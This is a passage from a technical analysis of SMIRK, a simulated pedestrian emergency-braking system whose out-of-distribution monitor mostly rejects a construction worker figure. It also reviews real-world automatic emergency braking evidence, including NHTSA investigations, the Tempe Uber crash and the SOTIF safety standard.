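SMIRK runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industrial driving simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD) is limited to a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The team chose these ideal conditions to make a complete safety case feasible.

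When the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds, or 78 m at 70 km/h, the detector examines the latest image from a camera that takes ten images a second. The detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters. The car brakes only if an autoencoder and a rule check both accept the detection.

The alarm blocks braking because the team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than false braking but much easier for the driver to control. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a paper from SMIRK's development, makes a similar comparison but describes the monitor as protection against missed pedestrians. The finished monitor can't protect against them because it runs only after the detector has detected a pedestrian.

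After an alarm, the driver is supposed to handle the situation. But SMIRK has no user interface, so the driver does not learn that the system has detected a possible pedestrian and will not brake.

### Numerical requirements

SMIRK's basic rule is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned this rule into two requirements. Together, the detector and monitor must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds, and reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

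Several numerical limits make these requirements testable:

- Within 80 m, the system must find at least 93% of pedestrians and locate them to within 50 cm.
- Within 50 m, it may miss at most 7%.
- Within 80 m, it may produce false positives at a rate of at most 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

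The system must also recognize upright pedestrians within 50 m regardless of their pose, size or appearance. It does not have to recognize people who are sitting or lying on the road.

### Eight people and five shapes

The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, either crossing the road at various speeds, angles and distances or moving along it toward or away from the camera. Together, the eight figures account for the 4,928 pedestrian scenarios in RISE's *SMIRK Dataset*. Each shape crossed the road in 20 scenarios. The camera car stood still throughout.

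The team assigned each figure and shape to only one of three data sets:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

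Images of the same figure in this simulator are very similar. A random split would have put all eight figures in the training data of both networks, so the tests could not have measured how the networks respond to a new figure. With the split the team used, every figure in the two test sets is new to both the detector and the monitor. All eight figures, including the construction worker, belong to the ODD.

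Only about 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and 0.23% contain a cylinder. The team found that the detector needed these few cylinder images to learn to distinguish people from shapes.

### Which part of the image to score

The team first calculated the autoencoder's reconstruction error over the whole image, but unusual objects changed it too little for the monitor to reject the simple shapes. With SMIRK's camera, an adult 50 m away is about 30 pixels tall and 9 wide, which is less than 0.1% of the image. If an unfamiliar object of that size raised the squared error inside its outline by 0.05, the mean over the whole image would rise by only about 0.00004. The first figure is more than ten times the alarm threshold the team eventually used, and the second is about 1% of it.

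The team then tried three ways of scoring only the area around the detector's box. One cut out a square around the centre of the box. Another padded the whole box with grey pixels to make a square. The most successful stretched the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.

Borg and colleagues do not explain why stretching worked best. One possible reason is that grey padding is easy to reconstruct and so dilutes the error, much as the background does in a whole image, whereas a stretched object fills the area that the autoencoder scores. But stretching discards the object's proportions, so the monitor receives a cube that looks as tall and narrow as a person.

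Stretching the pedestrian's image cannot add detail either. The published compression rate implies that the autoencoder receives about 10,000 colour pixels, while a person 50 m away covers about 270. At that distance, most of the pixels the monitor scores are therefore interpolated from those 270.

Scoring the box also makes the monitor dependent on the detector, because a badly drawn box gives the monitor a badly cropped image. Such a monitor may also be worse at recognizing fog or darkness, for which the whole-image score had looked promising. The team expects future monitors to combine several image regions.

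### The threshold, the minimum distance and the memory

At the alarm threshold of 0.004, the monitor rejects about as many samples as there are outliers in the validation images, which are part of the development data held back from training. If 0.23% of the 27,843 validation images show a cylinder, there are about 64 outliers, and the monitor rejects about 64 samples. If ten of the rejected samples are people, about ten cylinders get through.

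This method makes the numbers of false and missed alarms about equal, regardless of which error is worse. It also uses a single shape to represent everything unfamiliar.

At short range, the reconstruction errors for people and cylinders overlapped, which the team attributes to a lack of close-up training images. They compared the scores at all distances with those beyond 10, 20 and 30 m. The monitor was very accurate beyond 30 m, but a 30 m limit would have switched it off for much of the approach, so they chose 10 m. The monitor is off within 10 m, so it can't block braking for someone who first appears there.

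Once SMIRK's monitor has rejected an object, the object stays rejected regardless of later images. This is practical only because the ODD never contains more than one object, so SMIRK does not have to work out which object it rejected earlier.

The memory protects against false braking. If a cone had an independent 5% chance of passing the monitor in each image, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 images. With the memory, a cone that the monitor rejects in the first image cannot pass later.

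But for a pedestrian, the same rule can turn one false alarm into a missed obstacle. SMIRK brakes as soon as a detection passes all the checks, so the outcome can depend on the first image that the monitor scores. If the monitor rejects the pedestrian in that image, the car will not brake for her at all, even if she looks ordinary in the next one.

### False positives and lost detections

The team tested the detector with and without the monitor on both test sets. Within 80 m, the results were:

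| Test set | False positives, detector alone | False positives, with monitor | Correct detections, detector alone | Correct detections, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 101,320 | 101,300 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 151,976 | 149,214 |

On the internal test set, the monitor removed 431 false positives and 20 correct detections. But on the verification set, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, or about nine correct detections for each false positive.

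The false positives include boxes on shapes and boxes that fit real people poorly (IoU below 0.5). Subtracting the published counts for people from the totals shows that 306 of the 330 false positives in the verification data were on shapes and 24 were on people. The monitor removed all 306 on shapes and one of those on people. The remaining 23 were therefore all on real pedestrians, for whom braking could be correct.

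The same subtraction gives 708 images of shapes within 80 m in each test set. The detector alone mistook 60% of the spheres and cones for pedestrians, and 43% of the cubes and pyramids. Without the monitor, SMIRK would have braked for many of these objects.

The number of shapes in the test strongly affects whether the system meets the limit on false positives. Only 708 of the verification images within 80 m, or 0.45%, show shapes. A limit of 0.1% allows 158 false positives across all the images, so the system could mistake shapes for pedestrians in more than a fifth of those 708 images and still pass.

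On the verification data, the results for four of the requirements were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

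The monitor allowed the system to meet the limit on false positives, but it also raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. One published table gives 2,972 for 50 m, but that is the figure for 80 m. Two other tables give 2,927, which is also the sum of the 165 original misses and the 2,762 lost detections.

The result for sequences is less clear because the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the team's results use a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, while the system with the monitor meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

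The sequences also show that the lost detections came in runs. The monitor rejected 2,762 correct detections and added about 3,300 sequences with two misses, which a single miss can't produce. If each run was unbroken, the average length was roughly ten images, or one second. Waiting for the next image would therefore often not have helped, even without the memory.

### Most of the lost detections show one man

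The published results also give separate counts for women, men and children. The verification data contain one figure of each kind, so these counts show whom the monitor rejected:

| Figure | Correct detections before the monitor | Rejected by the monitor | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

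The construction worker accounts for 92% of the lost detections. This is an inference from the tables and the way Borg and colleagues divided the pedestrian figures, not something they state. The sizes of the three groups support it, since each contains about 69,300 images, as expected if each group consists of one figure going through the same scenarios.

The detector alone missed the worker in only 54 images. Although he was unfamiliar to both networks, the detector usually recognized him as a pedestrian, but the monitor often rejected those detections.

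The woman and the child were also absent from training, and the monitor accepted almost all their detections. Something about the worker's appearance, possibly his clothing, probably made him harder to reconstruct, but Borg and colleagues do not say what he wears. Real pedestrian braking systems may still have difficulty with the high-visibility clothing of road workers, according to an October 2025 report by AAA, an American motoring association. Those systems are different, so the report does not show that clothing was the cause here.

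All the lost detections were within 50 m. At greater distances, a person covers so few pixels that differences in clothing may barely show, while a closer view contains more detail that the autoencoder can reconstruct incorrectly. This could also explain the monitor's poor performance at short range, which the team attributed to a lack of training images.

The system easily meets the 7% limit on the miss rate when all three people are counted together, but it would exceed the limit for the worker alone. The verification data contain 30,731 images of the child within 50 m, and the worker should have about as many because he went through the same scenarios. The system missed the worker in at least 2,546 images, which gives a miss rate of about 8.3%. This result is also hard to reconcile with the requirement to recognize people regardless of their appearance.

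The team looked closely at one group, children, which they called the most troublesome. But most misses of the child occurred beyond 80 m, outside the range of the requirements. Within 80 m, the detector and monitor together missed the child 294 times and the worker at least 2,546 times.

Both the detector and the monitor had trouble with people at the edge of the image. Without the monitor, the detector missed 165 of them in the verification data. The monitor rejected 7% of correct detections at the edge, compared with 1.4% of all correct detections. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with false alarms at the edge of real driving images. However, only 61 of the 2,762 correct detections that the monitor rejected were at the edge, so it mostly rejected the worker when he was not cut off by the edge of the image.

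### The cost of blocking

Within 80 m, the monitor caused 2,762 of the system's 2,972 misses, or 93%. These results can be used in the earlier risk analysis, where a blocking alarm lowers the risk only if the severity of a miss, relative to false braking, is below a certain ratio. Suppose the radar reports equally many pedestrians and shapes, and treat each image as a separate decision:

| People in the test | Share of their images that the monitor wrongly rejects | Blocking lowers risk below a ratio of |
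|---|---|---|
| Internal test, two figures | 0.02% | About 3,100 |
| Verification, three figures | 1.8% | About 24 |
| Construction worker only | 5.0% | About 9 |

The ratio changes by a factor of more than 100 between the two test sets, mainly because one of them includes the worker. Both sets have too few figures for a reliable estimate for the public. If nine out of ten objects the radar reports are pedestrians, each ratio falls to a ninth of its value. Blocking would then lower the risk for the worker only if a miss were slightly less severe than false braking, which contradicts the team's rating.

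The argument for blocking is that the detector alone so often mistakes shapes for people. But in a car with no other system that brakes for solid objects in its path, some of the false positives the monitor removed could have prevented a collision.

The lost detections would also be more dangerous at speeds below 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), or when someone steps into the road less than 50 m from the car. A faster car approaching someone standing in the road reaches a TTC of four seconds while it is still more than 50 m away. The monitor rejected nobody at that distance, so the car would probably brake at once.

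Retraining the autoencoder on images of the worker would probably make the monitor reject him less often, but it might still reject someone else in unusual clothes. A higher threshold might also help, but the published tables cover only one threshold, so they do not show how many shapes the monitor would accept at a higher one.

A cone and a construction worker can both look unfamiliar to the monitor. So it could safely block braking only if it accepted every kind of pedestrian, including those nobody thought to include in the training data.

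### The driving tests

For the driving tests, the team varied the pedestrian's type, starting position, distance, direction and speed, as well as the car's speed. This gave 2,430 combinations. The tests with shapes had fewer variables and 324 combinations. The team used pairwise testing, which selects a small set of scenarios that includes every pair of settings at least once. For example, the child appears at least once at each distance, but not with every combination of distance and car speed.

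The method produced 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. The team ran all 38, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. A pedestrian scenario counted as a success if SMIRK started to brake, even if the car still hit the pedestrian.

SMIRK braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It braked at the first image after the radar reported a time to collision below four seconds. The repeats were also successful, and SMIRK never braked for a shape. The median processing time was 22 ms and the longest was 51.6 ms, well within the 100 ms between images. At 15 m/s, the car travels 33 cm in 22 ms.

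In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran toward the car, and braking cut its speed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s.

This second collision is hard to explain. If the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the start, its impact speed would have been only about 3.4 m/s for a pedestrian running at 3 m/s. The brakes must have started to work just before the impact. The team measured SMIRK's reaction time from the first radar report of a TTC below four seconds, so a late radar report would not appear as a delay. Neither would a slow response by the simulated brakes.

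In 20 of the 23 scenarios without a collision, the car stayed at least 12 m from the pedestrian, and the median smallest distance was 19 m. The distances were this large because the car braked fully at a TTC of four seconds, when there is often plenty of time left. On a real road, many people four seconds ahead would move out of the car's path, or the driver would slow down. Full braking that early could seem unnecessary to the driver behind.

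The driving tests did not reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, for a total of eight encounters including repeats, and SMIRK braked at once each time. If the monitor rejected him in 8% of encounters, there would still be about a 50% chance that all eight would succeed. A small driving test can show that the parts of the system work together, but it can easily miss an error that occurs in 8% of encounters with one type of pedestrian.

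The rate of false braking is also uncertain. None of the 26 tests caused false braking, but the true rate for such scenarios could still be as high as 11%, even if every test were independent. The repeats differ only slightly from the originals, so the evidence is weaker than 26 independent tests would provide.

Some speeds in the results also don't match the test plan. In scenario 6, the car should travel at 15 to 20 m/s, but the results list an initial speed of 3.73 m/s. Several other scenarios have similar mismatches, so the tests may not cover every pair of settings that the team intended.

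### Simple shapes, radar and later versions

Borg and colleagues consider the lack of variety in their images an important limitation. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes contain only what the team adds. A real camera would record signs, trees, parked bicycles and many other things that a detector could mistake for a person, and some would look much more like a person than a cube or a pyramid does. The monitor's perfect record on shapes is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a statue or a life-size advertisement.

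The radar signals are also crude. All pedestrians, including the child, have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simple spherical one. A radar detection triggers every decision, so more realistic signatures might change when, or whether, SMIRK examines an object. The team acknowledges that this might have changed the results of the driving tests. In earlier work, they found that nearly identical scenarios in two simulators could produce considerably different results.

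The tests cover only the conditions for which the team designed SMIRK, so they don't show whether the monitor would raise an alarm in fog or at night, or whether blocking would be suitable in those conditions.

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* describes plans for a later version that would adapt to each car by retraining its networks every night. The detector and monitor could then change daily and differ between cars. Terrosi and colleagues' experiments show why test results from one version might not apply to the next. A monitor that accepts a construction worker today might reject him after retraining, especially if the car has driven for weeks without encountering one.

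Later researchers have built on SMIRK to create a larger dataset with groups of pedestrians who merge or separate as they cross. Groups would also require a change to SMIRK's memory. If the monitor rejected one person and the system then mistook another pedestrian for that person, it could fail to brake for the second pedestrian, whom the monitor had never scored.

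## Missed obstacles and false braking in cars on the road

SMIRK exists only in a simulator, but millions of cars on public roads have automatic emergency braking (AEB). Their crashes and their owners' complaints provide evidence about both missed obstacles and false braking, but this evidence is much coarser than a test on labelled images. Police and owners do not know what the detector reported, and carmakers rarely publish how their systems decide to brake.

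### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

The largest recent US estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

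The analysts did not know how far each vehicle had driven, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It takes a kind of crash that AEB should not affect as a measure of time spent in traffic. Here that was a crash in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The estimated reduction is:

reduction = 1 − (A₁/B₁) / (A₀/B₀)

A is the number of crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead, and B is the number in which another vehicle hits it from behind. The subscript 1 stands for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without it. If cars without AEB have 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the reduction is 50%. The analysts also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, vehicle type and other factors.

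| Reduction (95% confidence interval) | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because police records often omit the rest. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same data, gave nearly the same overall figures. It also found that AEB prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in model-year 2015–2017 cars and 52% in model-year 2021–2023 cars.

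Automatic emergency braking has a real but small benefit for pedestrians. Some people step out too late for any car to stop, some drivers switch the system off, and a car that slows from 60 to 20 km/h and still injures someone counts as a crash. The small benefit therefore does not mean that detectors miss nine out of ten pedestrians. The PARTS data recorded only whether a car left the factory with the system, and did not distinguish camera-only systems from those that also use radar.

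AEB also prevented a smaller share of front-to-rear crashes in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. This could be because rain and snow produced unfamiliar images, but wet roads also lengthen the braking distance, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

The method uses crashes in which the car is hit from behind as a control, to estimate how much time the car spent in traffic. If false braking causes more of these crashes, AEB looks more effective than it is. If AEB increased them by 5%, the true reduction would be 46.6% rather than 49.1%. If cars with pedestrian braking had 5% more of them than other cars, the 8.5% reduction would fall to about 4%. There is no evidence of an increase that large, and PARTS cites comparisons based on miles travelled in support of its control, but the estimates cannot be used to show that false braking is rare.

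### The Honda investigations

Most public evidence about false braking comes from drivers' complaints to NHTSA. The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*, agency staff examine the vehicles themselves during the engineering analysis.

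Two Honda investigations have reached that stage. The larger one covers CR-Vs from 2017 to 2022 and Accords from 2018 to 2022. When NHTSA upgraded it, the agency had 1,294 complaints of unwanted braking, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. With reports from Honda added and duplicates removed, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. There were more injury incidents than crashes, so the braking itself presumably hurt some people.

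The smaller investigation covers an estimated 295,125 Insights and Passports. NHTSA had 46 complaints when it opened the case in March 2024. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records 106 by 17 January 2025, when the agency upgraded the investigation. Honda knew of another 412 reports, some of them duplicates, and together the complaints and reports concerned 475 different vehicles. Three alleged a crash, and none alleged a death. The number of injury reports is unclear because the document's summary gives two, while its table lists three, with eight people hurt.

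Neither investigation has produced a public explanation of the cause. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. The cars could still have been defective, because an error that depends on one bend in a certain light would be hard to reproduce at a dealership. TFLcar reported in January 2025 that Honda had not recalled the Insight and Passport, and neither investigation appears to have since led to a recall or been closed.

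In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into "phantom braking" that covered nearly 695,000 Teslas. It concerned sudden slowing under cruise control and Autopilot, not AEB. According to Mint (2026), which cites Reuters, the agency found a low demonstrated risk after Tesla updated its software. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with three in 2026 before the investigation closed.

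### What complaints can measure

The 475 Insight and Passport reports amount to 1.6 for every 1,000 vehicles, but this is not a rate of false braking. Nobody has published how far the cars drove or how often they braked by themselves. If each car had driven 50,000 km, there would be one report for every 31 million km. The true rate of false braking could be many times higher, since most drivers probably don't report a single harmless jolt to a regulator. It could also be lower if many of the reports describe justified braking.

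About 2.4% of the CR-V and Accord complaints alleged a crash, as did 2.8% of those about the Insight and Passport. These figures are the closest public measure of how severe false braking is. Both are probably too high, because drivers who have crashed have more reason to complain.

Complaint numbers also depend on publicity, so they can rise even when the cars have not changed. Complaints about Teslas rose after the company stopped using radar in 2021, but they also rose after it announced a recall for phantom braking that year.

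Drivers cannot observe what triggers false braking, so they can only infer the cause from what they saw. In comments to NHTSA, truck drivers blamed shadows, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. Radar cannot detect a shadow, so either a camera triggered the braking or the drivers were wrong about the cause.

Complaints are even less informative about missed obstacles. Drivers notice when the car brakes for no reason, but a driver who brakes in time for a pedestrian never learns whether the system had detected the pedestrian. After a collision, the driver may not know whether the system should have intervened.

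Carmakers have better data. In the CR-V and Accord case, NHTSA asked Honda for its required false positive rate and its receiver operating characteristic curve, whose area is the AUROC. The agency also asked how the system handles false radar targets, how far a sensor can be misaligned before the car reports a fault, and for any stored logs of braking events, with the speed, duration and deceleration of each. The legible parts of American Honda's published reply refer to confidential files, and much of the rest is blacked out. With the braking logs, outsiders could check drivers' accounts against what the cars did, though they would still need camera images to judge whether the road was clear.

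### Trucks that brake for plates, bridges and the next lane

For heavy trucks, the public record more often shows what the vehicle reacted to. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadias built between 2017 and 2022. FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* describes 18 initial complaints, ranging from a brief touch of the brakes to a full stop in a traffic lane. Land Line gives a later total of hundreds of reports, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 that alleged an injury and one that involved a death. NHTSA has not confirmed that false braking caused each crash. Land Line does not mention a recall or a decision to close the investigation.

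NHTSA's engineers reproduced unwanted braking in a Freightliner Cascadia. The truck braked hard when they tested it with a steel trench plate, a flat metal sheet used to cover holes at roadworks. Daimler Truck North America (DTNA), which makes Freightliners, replied that the plate did not represent real driving, as Adler reported for FreightWaves. However, such plates are common on city streets, and trucks can safely drive over them.

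A bridge can also cause false braking. In a bulletin about its Detroit Assurance system, DTNA warned drivers that a feature of one southbound overpass in Kentucky could trigger AEB. It recommended that drivers avoid the overpass until the state had dealt with the problem, or else keep to the far-right lane or be ready to override the brakes. Such a feature can cause the same error in many trucks, and DTNA's engineers thought that other manufacturers' systems would probably react to this one too.

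Paccar's recall 26V744, from November 2026, covers more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks of model year 2027. According to Land Line, the radar software fails to save the radar's mounting position setting and reverts to a default position too far to the left. The truck may then brake for stationary or slow objects in the left lane. Dealers will update the software.

Paccar estimates that 0.1% of the trucks, about six, have the fault. It had already received eight warranty claims and eight reports, so the estimate looks low unless several concern the same truck. Nobody had reported an injury. Soon after the recall, NHTSA moved to delay the rule that will require AEB in new cars.

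Ford had a related problem in 2015, though in adaptive cruise control. Work Truck's *Ford Recalls F-150 Pickups for Unexpected Braking* (2015) reports a recall of 33,481 pickups whose radar could wrongly place a large, highly reflective truck in the pickup's lane as the pickup passed it.

A crookedly mounted radar could also put objects in the wrong place. DTNA's *Detroit Assurance Frontend Radar (RDF)* (2021) requires mechanics to set the radar within one degree of vertical and warns that a bend in the bracket is sometimes impossible to see. A tilt of one degree moves the centre of the beam up or down by about 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m, which could matter for a low bridge or a plate on the road. But misalignment is not the confirmed cause of any of the cases above.

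### The missed pedestrian in Tempe

The best-documented missed obstacle involves an experimental car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the classification changed:

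| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
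| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software labeled unknown objects "other". Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it could not tell that the woman was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and the system could brake at up to 7 m/s². To stop before hitting her, it had to start braking when it was 1.4 s away at that speed (v/(2a)), which was more than four seconds after the radar first detected her. The system recognized the emergency at 1.2 s, too late to stop.

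Even then the system did not brake, because Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to guard against false alarms. During this delay, called action suppression, the system checked the hazard and waited for the operator to react. The engineers had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking.

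The car covered about 19 m during the delay. The system was designed to brake hard after the delay only if it could still avoid the collision completely. It could not, so it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 s before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

Based on the recorded speeds, full braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2 s mark would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph and given the pedestrian almost half a second longer to get out of the way. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because the design also limited how quickly deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 s to reach their maximum.

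The operator was meant to be the safeguard against these limitations, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. She was looking down for most of the six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. A blocking alarm also relies on the driver as the safeguard.

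The Volvo also had a factory AEB, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, the factory AEB would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

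Those results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to react to pedestrians. The system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph. After the crash, Uber left the factory AEB on, kept each object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

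### Would a camera monitor have helped?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor on the camera could have changed the outcome only if the image looked unfamiliar and the system responded usefully to the alarm, and the cases differ on both points.

| Kind of cause | Case | Likely help from a camera OOD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene | Steel plate, Kentucky overpass | Possible with a blocking alarm |
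| Sensor misalignment | Crooked radar (no confirmed case) | Unlikely |
| Software setting | Paccar | Unlikely |
| Decision logic | Tempe | Only with a different response to unknown objects |
| Not public | Honda | Unknown |

The plate and the overpass may have triggered braking because they returned strong radar echoes, even though they look ordinary in a photograph. If so, a camera monitor would raise no alarm. A system that brakes only when the camera detector also finds a vehicle, as SMIRK does with pedestrians, could avoid the error without an OOD monitor. The monitor would help only if the detector misclassified the plate or the bridge as a vehicle. A monitor whose alarm blocks braking could also be dangerous in such a place. If it flagged the whole overpass as unfamiliar, the truck would not brake for a stationary car on it.

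An out-of-distribution monitor would not catch a wrong radar setting in a Paccar truck, because the road looks normal and the detector would correctly box the vehicle in the left lane. To catch this fault, the truck would have to compare each vehicle's position in the camera image with its position according to the radar, which requires no model of the training data. A constant sideways difference would suggest a wrong setting or a crooked sensor.

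In Tempe, the system already had something like an OOD alarm. It repeatedly labelled the woman "other", meaning she fitted none of its classes, and responded by treating her as a stationary object. A separate monitor that flagged her as unfamiliar would not have helped if the system had responded to its alarm the same way.

A braking alarm might have saved her, but a camera monitor would have had little time to raise one. She becomes visible in the camera recordings about two seconds before impact, 0.6 s before the car had to brake. At four images a second, the monitor would have had two or three images to work with. The recordings may understate how visible she was to a person, since NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than the forward-facing dash camera video suggests. A monitor that reacted to the constantly changing classification could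 have raised an alarm sooner, because the lidar data had produced conflicting labels from four seconds before impact. But it would also have had to avoid braking for every distant object with an unstable label, the problem that led Uber to add the delay.

### OOD monitors in production cars

There appears to be no public record of a production AEB system that uses an OOD monitor. None of the investigation and recall documents described here mentions one. This is only weak evidence that carmakers do not use them, because Honda's answers about its system logic are confidential and other manufacturers publish no more than Honda does.

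Production vehicles do have simpler checks on their sensors. A service bulletin from Kenworth describes an update that makes the Bendix Wingman radar system more sensitive to snow or ice on the radar. When the system detects a covering, it switches itself off and notifies the driver. This is a form of degraded mode, but the system checks the condition of the sensor, not how much the scene differs from training data. A clean radar would therefore pass the check even when facing the steel plate or the Kentucky overpass.

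## How a monitor is validated through safety cases, standards and required tests

Before a monitor goes into a production car, its developers need to show that the car is safer with it than without it. The usual way is a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence. For a monitor in emergency braking, the argument has to establish four things:

- The monitor raises an alarm on the inputs that would otherwise lead to a wrong braking decision.
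- It seldom prevents correct braking or causes braking for nothing.
- The alarm comes early enough for the response to help.
- The car causes less harm with the monitor than without it.

A monitor can have a high detection rate, few false alarms and a fast response and still not make the car safer. In the earlier worked example, even a fairly selective monitor made the car less safe at some severity ratios, whether its alarm blocked braking or triggered it.

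Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers derive a component's requirements from those of the whole system. The engineers work out how the component could contribute to each hazard and then set limits on that contribution. If the monitor's alarm blocks braking, it can cause missed obstacles, so the requirements must limit how often the monitor rejects a real pedestrian. If the alarm triggers braking, it can cause false braking, so they must limit how often the alarm is raised when the road is clear.

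### Known and unknown hazards in SOTIF

The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by a malfunction, such as a broken camera. A second standard, ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards caused by a function that is inadequate even when nothing is broken. For example, SOTIF applies when a detector misses a person in fog because it wasn't trained on foggy images.

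SOTIF also covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, though not deliberate attacks. Paying less attention because the car can brake by itself is arguably foreseeable misuse. If so, developers can't justify a blocking alarm just by saying that an attentive driver would brake.

Borg and colleagues summarize the SOTIF process as a loop. Developers specify the function, analyse its risks and accept those that are low enough. For each remaining risk, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the hazardous behaviour. If the system's expected response to these conditions is unacceptable, they modify the function, update the requirements and repeat the loop.

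If the expected response is acceptable, developers move on to testing. In verification, they check that the system meets its requirements in known hazardous scenarios. In validation, they search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any they find to the known ones. They can stop when they estimate that the chance of encountering a remaining unknown hazard is acceptably low.

Adding an OOD monitor is one way to modify the function, but it also introduces new hazards, so developers have to repeat the risk analysis afterwards. SMIRK's monitor often rejected correct detections of a construction worker, which is now a known hazardous scenario under SOTIF. If the team retrained the autoencoder on images of this worker, they would need to run the next test with other people the monitor had not seen.

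A monitor can also help find unknown hazards after the car is on sale. Hodge and colleagues argue that a deployed system must keep checking whether it meets its requirements and log any violations that would invalidate the safety case. An alarm could trigger the car to save images of a scene that the developers never considered. However, the log would contain only what the monitor flags. If the detector and the autoencoder have both learned to overlook people half hidden by parked cars, no image will be saved. Developers would also have to check a random sample of unflagged images, or cases in which the driver braked hard and the system did nothing.

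### The six stages of AMLAS

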